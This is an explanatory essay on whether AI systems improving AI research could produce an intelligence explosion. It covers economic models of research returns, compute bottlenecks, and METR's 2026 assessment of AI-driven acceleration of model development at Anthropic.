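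Walsh's argument from computational complexity goes further, because it concerns problems that stay hard however fast computers become. Suppose the time needed to solve a puzzle doubles with each added piece. A computer a million times as fast could then handle only 20 more pieces in the same time. Other problems are undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve every case. Walsh admits that such results often describe the worst case and that AI relies on shortcuts that work well in practice, but he expects even a superhuman mind's shortcuts to fail on some problems.

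This rules out a machine that can solve everything, but an explosion doesn't require one. Human scientists face the same hard problems and still make progress. Chalmers made a similar point in 2012 against the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord, who had argued that an ordinary computer could never create a machine of a more powerful mathematical type. Chalmers replied that mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein may all belong to the same type, yet they differ enormously in intelligence.

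### Speed and the human level

Walsh adapts his "fast-thinking dog" from an example of Vinge's. A dog that thought much faster would still be unlikely to play chess, so faster chips alone do not bring greater intelligence. This is a good objection to predicting superintelligence from hardware speed. It is weaker against Chalmers, who does not count faster thinking as an increase in intelligence.

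Speed could still matter a great deal once a machine could do research. Chalmers imagines a being that achieves as much in one second as hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years, and he thinks it would be many levels beyond people. Even if intelligence stopped rising soon after the human level, large numbers of fast machines might produce something close to a Singularity. Kelly's point about slow experiments would still apply, though.

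Walsh's "anthropocentric" objection is that nothing makes the human level a natural tipping point. Human intelligence varies, and it is unclear whether a machine would have to surpass the average person or the most intelligent one who ever lived. In his view, anyone who assumes that people are intelligent enough to start an intelligence explosion is assuming the conclusion.

Chalmers agrees that people might not be at a takeoff point, though he thinks their ability to program suggests that they are. He also allows that a self-improving process might start with a machine well below the human level. The human level has some practical importance, because people now do most AI research and a machine that matched them could join in. But this would only add researchers, and whether it set off an explosion would again depend on how much the extra research achieved.

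### Fizzle, combustion or explosion

Yudkowsky describes this as a problem about returns on investment, meaning how much additional ability an AI system gains when it uses its abilities to improve itself. He illustrates it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down after 28 minutes.

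That pace was slow only because a small fraction of the neutrons, about 0.6 per cent, emerged late. If k had been 1.0006 without them, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. Growth continued because k was above 1, but the delay determined its speed, much as generation times do in Ord's models. Yudkowsky says that he is not arguing from this analogy, and he uses k as a metaphor to distinguish three cases:

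| Case | k | Argument for it | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fizzle | below 1 | Each further gain takes exponentially more computing power. | Machines equal to great scientists may exist but add little, and life goes on much as before. |
| Combustion | slightly above 1 | People have long reinvested their discoveries, and growth has stayed roughly exponential. | AI gradually raises economic growth, until the economy perhaps doubles in a month to a year. |
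| Explosion | well above 1 | People could never use their discoveries to redesign their own brains, but AI could redesign itself. | One system improves itself quickly, before it needs new chip factories. |

In the fizzle, an amount of work w might bring a gain of only log w. In base 10, 1,000 units of work bring a gain of 3. If the system reinvests that gain, it has 1,003 units to work with, and the gain rises only to 3.0013. Further reinvestment changes almost nothing. Thorstad's evidence from chess and weather prediction suggests roughly this pattern, if progress in those fields is measured on the right scales.

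Yudkowsky's evidence for the explosion comes from human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from the ape-like *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so improvements to the brain do not seem to have become exponentially harder. He calls this version of the argument incredibly oversimplified. It also has a selection problem, because only creatures whose ancestors became intelligent can study the question, and they would find a successful history behind them even if such histories were rare. Natural selection may also be a poor guide to how hard the same improvements would be for engineers.

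Yudkowsky left calculating k for AI as an open problem. He proposed that each side write down its own curve of returns and say which historical observations would refute it. Walsh's and Thorstad's objections do not show that AI+ or AI++ is impossible, and Walsh expects superhuman machines within 30 or 40 years. But supporting the claim that AI+ would lead to AI++ within decades requires measuring how much each gain in AI adds to the next.

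## Do discoveries get harder faster than AI gets better at making them?

Economists measure how much each advance adds to the next with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995. He wanted to explain growth in the economy as a whole, but researchers now apply it to AI. It is the equation from which Ord derived his growth exponent:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β).

### The research equation

For AI, A usually stands for algorithmic efficiency. If better methods let developers train an equally good model with a third of the compute, A has tripled. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

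As before, L is the number of researchers, δ sets the overall pace, λ allows for duplicated work and β measures how quickly discoveries get harder. Twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast if λ is 1, but only about 1.5 times as fast if λ is 0.6, because some of them duplicate others' work.

The effect of β is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the percentage growth rate:

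growth rate of A = δL^λ / A^β.

The growth rate rises with the number of researchers and falls as past progress accumulates. With β at 0.4, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by about 24 per cent if the number of researchers stays the same. A fixed number of human researchers would therefore keep improving AI, but by a smaller percentage every year.

If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, their number rises in proportion to A, so L = cA for some constant c, and

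growth rate of A = δc^λ A^(λ−β).

With no new chips or people, progress therefore accelerates if the returns ratio, r = λ/β, exceeds 1 and slows if it is below 1.

The table keeps λ at 0.6 and varies β. In each case A starts at 1 and first doubles in 12 months.

| | r = 0.75 (β = 0.8) | r = 1 (β = 0.6) | r = 1.5 (β = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling takes | 13.8 months | 12 months | 10.4 months |
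| Fifth doubling takes | 20.9 months | 12 months | 6.9 months |
| Tenth doubling takes | 41.8 months | 12 months | 3.4 months |
| A after 5 years | 16 | 32 | 183 |
| A after 10 years | 95 | 1,024 | no value |

With a ratio of 1.5, efficiency becomes infinite after 7.7 years. This can't literally happen, since Ord shows that each round of improvement would have to take rapidly less time, approaching zero. But the acceleration in the early years could be real. With a ratio of 0.75, progress slows from the start, but AI is still 16 times as efficient after five years, so even a feedback loop that slows down can change the world a good deal.

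### Harder ideas and the returns ratio

Nobody can observe λ and β directly, but past growth reveals their ratio. Suppose research effort and efficiency have both grown at steady rates. The growing effort must then exactly offset the growing difficulty, or the growth rate of efficiency would have changed. It follows that

r = growth rate of A / growth rate of research effort.

In other words, the returns ratio is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of effort.

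The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors, including Jones. They calculated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971.

An eighteen-fold increase in research effort is just over four doublings. If transistor counts doubled every two years, they doubled about 21 times in the same period, which gives a returns ratio of about 5. At that ratio, if chips had been able to design their successors and the number of artificial engineers had risen in line with the number of transistors, progress would have accelerated even though discoveries were getting much harder. This is a simplification, because real chips also need factories and more transistors do not automatically provide more engineering ability. The skeptics' premise that ideas get harder to find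 is well supported, but it does not establish that the loop would fizzle out, because that depends on how much harder they get for each gain in efficiency.

Estimates for AI software lie closer to the threshold. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson conclude from the empirical evidence that feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns if AI completely automated AI research. Their conclusion does not imply that AI is close to doing so.

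Cunningham and colleagues collect the figures needed for such a calculation. Staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown two- or threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. The researchers assume that research effort roughly triples each year. Estimates of efficiency growth vary much more, and the table shows what each one would imply.

| What the estimate covers | Annual growth in efficiency | Implied returns ratio |
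|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| Pretraining of the largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| Pretraining, an estimate from 2024 | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| The whole development process | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| The whole development process, an estimate from 2026 | 10-fold | 2.1 |

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. The later stages have contributed a lot in recent years, which is a reason to prefer the estimates that cover all of training. But those two estimates differ enough to move the ratio from barely above 1 to more than 2.

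The disagreement is partly due to how researchers measure efficiency. They usually attribute any improvement in AI that more training compute can't explain to better algorithms, so their estimates also include any gains from other sources, such as better data. Beren Millidge, whom Cunningham and colleagues quote, argues that better data accounts for most of what others call algorithmic progress. If developers obtained that data by paying people to write examples and exercises, artificial researchers could keep up the pace only if they could produce equally useful data themselves.

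### If experiments need chips

In the model so far, research consists only of thinking. But testing an idea for a better training method also requires chips. If a company had a thousand times as many researchers and the same number of chips, most of the researchers might spend their time waiting to run tests.

How much this matters depends on how easily thought can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, replace L in the research equation with a combination of research labour and K, the compute available for experiments:

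F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

F is the effective research effort and γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well one input can replace the other. When σ is zero, the inputs are like left and right shoes, where more of one is useless without more of the other. The higher σ is, the better a company can make up for a shortage of chips by designing its experiments more carefully. In the table, the supply of chips is fixed and both inputs have equal weight.

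| Research labour | Effort if σ = 0.5 | Effort if σ = 1 | Effort if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |

When σ is below 1, effort has a ceiling, which is 2 in the first column, no matter how many artificial researchers the chips run. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as efficiency rises. If they did, a fixed number of human researchers could produce an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

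When σ is above 1, the original condition applies and the returns ratio only has to exceed 1. The case where σ equals 1 is in between, because the ratio is first multiplied by labour's weight. With equal weights, a ratio of 1.5 falls to 0.75, so the loop fizzles out instead of accelerating.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how four companies responded as compute became cheaper relative to staff. Their data cover OpenAI from 2016, DeepMind from 2014, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. If companies switch heavily to whichever input gets cheaper, the two are good substitutes. This approach gives a σ of 2.58, so when wages double relative to the price of compute, a company uses about six times as much compute per employee, and there would be no serious bottleneck.

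Their second approach allows for the growth of the models themselves. A trick that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so researchers need some experiments near the scale of the company's best model, and these get more expensive as that model grows. The input that matters is then the number of such experiments a company can afford:

E = x × (research compute / training compute).

The factor x accounts for learning from smaller experiments, and is 1,000 if researchers can reliably extrapolate from experiments a thousandth of the size. More efficient algorithms do not raise E, because they reduce the compute needed for the experiments and the large model in the same proportion. This approach gives an estimate for σ of −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, labour and experiments would be like the two shoes, where more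 of one is no use without more of the other, and an explosion driven by software alone would be very unlikely.

The same companies and years therefore support opposite conclusions, because the two approaches use different prices. Compute got much cheaper relative to wages, and companies devoted more of their spending to it, as one would expect if compute can replace workers. But the price of a near-frontier experiment rose even faster than wages. On the second approach, companies shifted their spending towards the input whose price was rising faster, as happens when they can't replace that input with the other.

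Whitfill and Wu do not claim to know which approach is right. They consider the data for the first one somewhat better. But if that approach were correct, accounting for the size of the training runs should not have changed its result, and the result changed completely.

The data are too weak to settle the matter. There are only 27 observations, and the companies do not publish their research compute. Whitfill and Wu assume that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This is a problem for the second approach, because a constant share implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. The share may also be far from a third. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10 per cent, though this estimate may not count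 the same things as Whitfill and Wu's figure. An error in the assumed share could affect the estimates of σ only if it changed over the years.

Artificial researchers might also ease the bottleneck by raising x. If each generation of AI got better at predicting the results of large tests from small ones, the same chips would yield a growing number of useful experiments. Whitfill and Wu treat x as fixed, so their model can't show how much this would help.

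Cunningham and colleagues suggest ways to find out. A company could give its teams random amounts of labour and compute and compare what they achieve, but this would be expensive. It would be much cheaper to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice as much compute, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would hardly help, the second approach is closer to the truth.

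Training compute could be a bottleneck too. The higher efficiency growth at large scale suggests that some past discoveries helped only because companies kept training bigger models. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case by setting capability equal to min(A, T) × T, where T is training compute. If T stays at 10, capability rises from 10 to 100 as A goes from 1 to 10. After that, it stays at 100 even if A reaches a million, because nobody would have the chips to use the artificial researchers' further discoveries.

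Whether companies will run short of chips is a separate question that depends on supply and money. Companies that earn more from AI can buy more compute to improve it. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in a larger version of their model, but leave it out of their main calculation because it would work more slowly than improvements in software.

### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

In the standard model, better algorithms only increase the number of artificial researchers. Tadepalli (2026) objects in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that this treats numbers as a substitute for talent. Alec Radford led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than he does, which is hard to believe.

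Tadepalli instead divides AI research into many tasks, all of them necessary. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of compute. An explosion needs both to improve fast enough, and fast progress in one can't make up for slow progress in the other.

Suppose efficiency soars and capability does not. People still have to do the remaining tasks, and these hold everything back. The most that research can achieve, with unlimited AI labour, is

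ceiling = L(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)),

where L is the number of human researchers and α the share of tasks that AI can do. Here σ measures how well one task can stand in for another, and Tadepalli uses 0.61. If AI can do half the tasks, research can reach at most about six times what the people would achieve alone. At 90 per cent the ceiling is about 370 times, and at 95 per cent over 2,000 times. Progress in capability pushes the ceiling up quickly, but it never removes it, because the model always leaves some tasks to people.

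Now suppose AI's capability rises sharply but its efficiency does not. A fixed amount of AI labour is then spread over more tasks, so each task gets less. If AI supplies the work of 900 researchers alongside 100 people, the total never exceeds the work of 1,000 researchers, even if AI can do almost everything.

Progress in efficiency and progress in capability each have their own returns ratio, and the smaller ratio determines the outcome. Tadepalli bases the efficiency ratio on published estimates of algorithmic progress. For capability, he uses METR's time horizon, which has doubled every four to seven months, and data on how long tasks take people. The distribution of task lengths shows what share of tasks is still too long for AI to handle.

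| | Central estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Returns ratio for capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |
| Returns ratio for efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Both central estimates are above 1, but the one for efficiency is only just above it. Tadepalli ran the model many times with inputs drawn from their ranges of uncertainty, and an explosion occurred in 49 per cent of runs. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of runs. No explosion occurred in the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency growth, but one occurred in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. Learning the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than everything else combined.

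As Tadepalli acknowledges, compute in his model only runs artificial researchers, which leaves out bottlenecks in experiments and training. The 49 per cent is therefore not the probability of an intelligence explosion, and if either bottleneck is serious, the true chance is lower. He also assumes that efficiency and capability will keep responding to progress as they have so far, which is a strong assumption about the last tasks that only people can do. His finding about what to measure seems more reliable than the figure, since the table of efficiency estimates above supports the same conclusion.

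### Spurts that end

Even a ratio above 1 might not stay there. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a training process with two parts, where AI can improve only one. If each part uses half the compute and AI reduces one part's use to zero, efficiency doubles and then stops rising. Some components also have limited room for improvement. Software that uses a chip at 50 per cent of its potential can only become twice as good. A company might see a "growth spurt", with progress accelerating until AI had used up the improvements it was best at finding.

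Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar threshold using a different method. He compares how much a gain in AI boosts later research with how fast research gets harder, and calls the result a reproduction number. Like Yudkowsky's k, it has to exceed 1 for gains to multiply. If it starts at 2 and falls steadily to zero as researchers exhaust an approach to AI, the process stops amplifying itself halfway through, when the number reaches 1. A new approach could start it again.

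Burtsev also shows why the speed of progress is a poor guide to whether the threshold has been crossed. More spending can make progress fast while the reproduction number stays below 1, and a process that has just passed 1 may at first amplify so slowly that nobody can tell it from ordinary growth.

His model suggests one reason studies of single companies could be too pessimistic. Suppose each of two companies has a reproduction number of 0.7 on its own, and improvements that spread from the other add 0.4. Neither would take off alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1. AI companies do learn from each other's papers, products and former employees, though nobody has measured how much this adds.

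A spurt in AI progress might also be confined to AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the economy. Only the narrow ones have to improve for the loop to continue. The researchers consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term, with rapid advances in programming and mathematics but slow progress in messier work. Such an acceleration would be a kind of intelligence explosion, but not yet a Singularity.

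### Below the threshold, for now

Cunningham and colleagues go on to estimate whether the loop is strong enough today. As their measure of capability they use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research organization Epoch AI calculates for each model from many benchmarks. They multiply three numbers:

returns ratio × gain in research effort per ECI point × ECI points per unit of efficiency.

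Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product of three numbers exceeds 1. The first, the returns ratio, is put at 1. The second is how much research productivity rises for each point a model gains in score. The third is how many points a model gains per unit increase in the natural logarithm of efficiency. It is about 6.5, so a rise of roughly 17 per cent in efficiency is worth one point. The second number therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, so to meet this condition, switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

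The actual figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI did not clearly benefit programmers. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high, and research depends on more than engineering, so the true figure is probably lower still. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough, though it appears to be getting stronger.

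This is a reasonable reading of thin evidence, but changing either of two assumptions could reverse it. The first is the returns ratio. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, the ratio would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent gain. If efficiency grew 2.5-fold, the threshold would rise to about 18 per cent. The second is that productivity rose at a steady 9 per cent a point, which is only the average. If the engineers' productivity doubled over the first 12 points and again over the last four, the gain would have been 6 per cent a point at first and 19 per cent recently, which is above the threshold. Companies' measurements of their recent speed-up therefore matter more than the two-year average.

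The futurist Ramez Naam is more skeptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself, while Cunningham and colleagues calculate that it would have to be less than twice as strong. The gap shows how little the data constrain such models. Naam asks for better data and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. He still expects very rapid progress by the standards of other technologies.

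In their post "Are we approaching an intelligence explosion?", the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas show that AI progress has sped up but that each unit of it has required more research spending than the last, according to Smith (2026) in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*. They also estimate a model of the feedback loop and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

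The research equation predicts rising costs whenever β is above zero, so rising costs are consistent with a ratio above 1 as well as one below it. The choice of units also matters. If an ECI point always takes 17 per cent more training compute, a company that relies on compute alone has to pay more for each point, even if a given percentage gain in efficiency never becomes harder to achieve. Garicano and Imas give a good reason not to expect acceleration without growing research effort, but whether AI labour could supply that effort depends on the ratio.

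### Is AI research like mathematics?

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcast host who writes about AI, thinks such estimates are based on the wrong evidence. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he predicts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. He expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field soon after that, and by 2030 at the latest.

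Patel bases his argument on recent progress in mathematics. In 2023, as Smith quotes him, a model could not reliably add four-digit numbers. About three years later, OpenAI's model solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. Patel attributes such progress to the fact that a computer can check the answers, so developers can give a model thousands of rounds of practice. Results in AI research can also be checked, since a new training method either improves the model or doesn't. He also thinks that much of AI research consists of easy improvements that no one has had time to make, which suits a system that can keep working indefinitely and has a good memory for neighbouring fields.

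If Patel is right, past averages are a poor guide, and this is a fair criticism of the 9 per cent figure. AI was little use to mathematicians until shortly before it became extremely useful, so a calculation based on the earlier years would have missed the change.

But results are much easier to check in mathematics. A computer can verify a formal proof in very little time, while testing a new training method means training a model, perhaps a large one. Some AI research is also easy to check, such as making existing software run faster. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most there and less with new neural network designs, which take much more time and computing to test. Easy gains also run out, and a system that collected them all at once would produce a temporary spurt.

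Patel also estimates that each automated researcher would do about 50 times as much work in a week as a person, because AI already works about ten times as fast and needs no nights or weekends off. The effect on research would depend on the chips. With 50 times the labour and the same compute for experiments, effective research effort would not quite double if σ is 0.5, as in the first column of the table of research effort, but would rise sixteen-fold if σ is 2. The analogy with mathematics makes it more plausible that AI will soon be able to do the research, but it doesn't show which of these columns is closer to the truth.

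## Is AI already speeding up its own improvement?

AI companies already use their models to develop new ones, so researchers can look for the effect inside the companies instead of relying only on theory. Four kinds of speed-up are easy to confuse:

- Programmers write code faster.
- Researchers get more research done.
- AI models improve faster.
- The pace of improvement keeps rising by itself, because each better model speeds up work on the next.

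Only the last is an intelligence explosion, and a large gain in coding speed can produce a much smaller gain in overall progress. Suppose AI lets researchers write code four times as fast, and coding used to take half their time. A day's work then takes five-eighths of a day, which makes them 1.6 times as productive. If experiments matter as much as labour and the company has no extra chips, research effort rises only 1.26-fold, the square root of 1.6. If better algorithms provide half of all progress and bigger training runs provide the rest, AI as a whole improves 1.13 times as fast. If the pace then stays at 1.13 times the original, no explosion occurs.

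### From code to research

In early 2025, AI tools could still slow programmers down. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?* describes a trial that METR, the organization behind the time-horizon measure, ran with 16 experienced developers. The developers listed real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for years, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. Tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed than when it wasn't. The developers had expected AI to make them 24 per cent faster, and even afterwards they believed it had made them 20 per cent faster.

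Most of them used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's figures for later models are very different. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day into its shared software as they did between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), writing for himself rather than METR, calculates that coding agents alone must have more than doubled what a researcher at the company achieves.

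For example, in a simple model where code and all other work carry equal weight, eight times the code multiplies research output by the square root of 8, or about 2.8. If code carries only a third of the weight, output doubles. But this assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before. If Claude writes three lines where a person would have written one, useful code has risen only 2.7-fold, and research output, with equal weights, has risen 1.6-fold. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion, and he notes that Claude checked his mathematics but no other person did.

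Surveys address research productivity more directly. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that the typical participant reported working three times as fast with AI. The same people estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. They put this multiplier at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and expected it to reach 2.5 by March 2027. METR gave tentative reasons to think that even these estimates were too high.

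Anthropic's staff report far larger gains. In informal Slack polls, users of its best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, this was double what staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR (2026) had already criticized the sample size, the wording and the coarseness of the questions in an earlier staff survey from Anthropic's February risk report.

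Developers in the 2025 trial overestimated their speed by a factor of nearly 1.5. The same error would reduce a 12-fold gain to about eightfold, which is still very large. Nobody knows whether the error is bigger or smaller with newer models.

Anthropic also tracks how much of its AI research Claude does. It rates the work on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI does everything with no person involved. At AL4, Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the share of work at this level rose from less than 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Claude had not reached AL5 in any area Anthropic measured.

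This is rapid automation, but its effect on speed depends on the rest of the work. If a quarter of a project took no time and the rest took as long as before, the project would go only a third faster. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that companies have no standard way to make such measurements, and that it is risky to let AI systems evaluate work done by AI.

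### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best evidence on overall progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic did not pay METR but let it use Anthropic's models for free.

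METR could see test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and Anthropic's own analyses of the speed-up. METR's main published measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

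*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR's overall judgement that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

A faster pace could have causes other than AI. The simplest would be faster growth in training compute, but METR is confident that this did not happen. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but calls this number very uncertain. If it is right, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help, instead of 1.9 times.

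METR thinks other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez says that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it but could not explain why it lasted. She also notes that it began around the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. One researcher told METR that colleagues had found promising directions because they could "spam 10 ideas at Claude". But people at Anthropic said that AI still mainly assists people and makes few contributions entirely on its own.

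Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove anything confidential, and METR reports that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, including most of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent figure. METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal, and adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

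Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that a full account of what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. This is a sensible reason for secrecy, but the secrecy leaves the public with much weaker evidence for what causes the speed-up than for the speed-up itself.

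### Other readings of the scores

The claim about speed also depends on how one interprets the scores. The table gives the main estimates of how fast Anthropic's models have improved since October 2025, compared with their earlier pace.

| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate from the AECI | 1.9 |
| METR's range when it varied the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
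| METR's estimate with models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Toby Ord's reading of the same scores | about 1.4 |

Ord's lower figure comes from treating Claude Mythos, a model from early 2026, as a special case. Mythos came from a much larger training run, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump removes much of the apparent change in pace. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* had raised the same possibility before METR's study. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggested that it was about five times as large, and Anthropic could not keep making its models larger at that rate.

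METR's finding about training compute doesn't entirely answer Ord. Compute can grow at a steady average pace and still reach the models in uneven steps, so a large step near the start of the new period would make the line after it look steeper. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, has a better reply. He points out that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, and that the test scores were the part Anthropic allowed it to publish. He may be right, but the public would again have to trust evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

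Rodriguez reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to check the result with public data. He expected to cast doubt on it but ended up convinced.

The other estimate of 1.4 comes from comparing Anthropic with its rivals. METR offers two possible explanations for it. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, in which case part of the later rise only corrected for that. Or its rivals may have tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks, which would make Anthropic's progress look smaller by comparison.

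AI progress can also accelerate without AI doing the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves, including straight lines and hyperbolas, to four measures of AI capability and tested how well each curve predicted data that had not been used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. One new method can therefore speed up progress for a while, and a graph of scores alone can't show whether the cause was a new method or a feedback loop.

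The AECI mostly covers tasks with answers that are easy to check. AI may have improved less at choosing a research question or noticing that an experiment makes no sense. METR lists this among the reasons it may have overestimated the acceleration, along with the possibility that progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow. METR also says it may have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates seem to have risen again recently and AECI scores have sometimes risen more slowly than the models' real-world effects (German translation of METR's summary, uncutnews.ch, *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*).

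### Public and internal models

People who looked only at released models had some reason to think little had changed. The public record, as thezvi describes it, showed a jump at Mythos and otherwise much the same rate of progress as before. METR had scores for three later models that Anthropic had not released. Anthropic finished training one in July 2026, one between August and September, and one between September and October.

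A change in the pace of AI progress is hard to detect soon after it happens. Suppose the best model's score used to rise by 10 points a year and began to rise by 20 a year in October 2025. By April 2026 it would be only 5 points above the old trend, which might be chance if scores usually vary by a few points. By October 2026 it would be 10 points above the trend, and chance would be a much less likely explanation. But if the public had seen nothing newer than the April model, they still couldn't easily tell whether the pace had doubled. A company that holds back its best models for longer than it used to will also make progress look slower to the public than it is.

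Anthropic's own published estimates rose over the same months. In the public version of its August risk report, the company acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI but put it below twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company also considered an overall speed-up above two plausible. METR calculated from one of the private indicators that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR said the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

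In September, Anthropic put the speed-up at a factor of 1.5 or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical report that accompanied the model, but did not claim a sustained doubling. The card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, gave 1.7. METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because it includes the newer internal models.

Anthropic's safety policy uses this factor of two as a threshold. The company reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, and can plausibly attribute the speedup to AI. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then.

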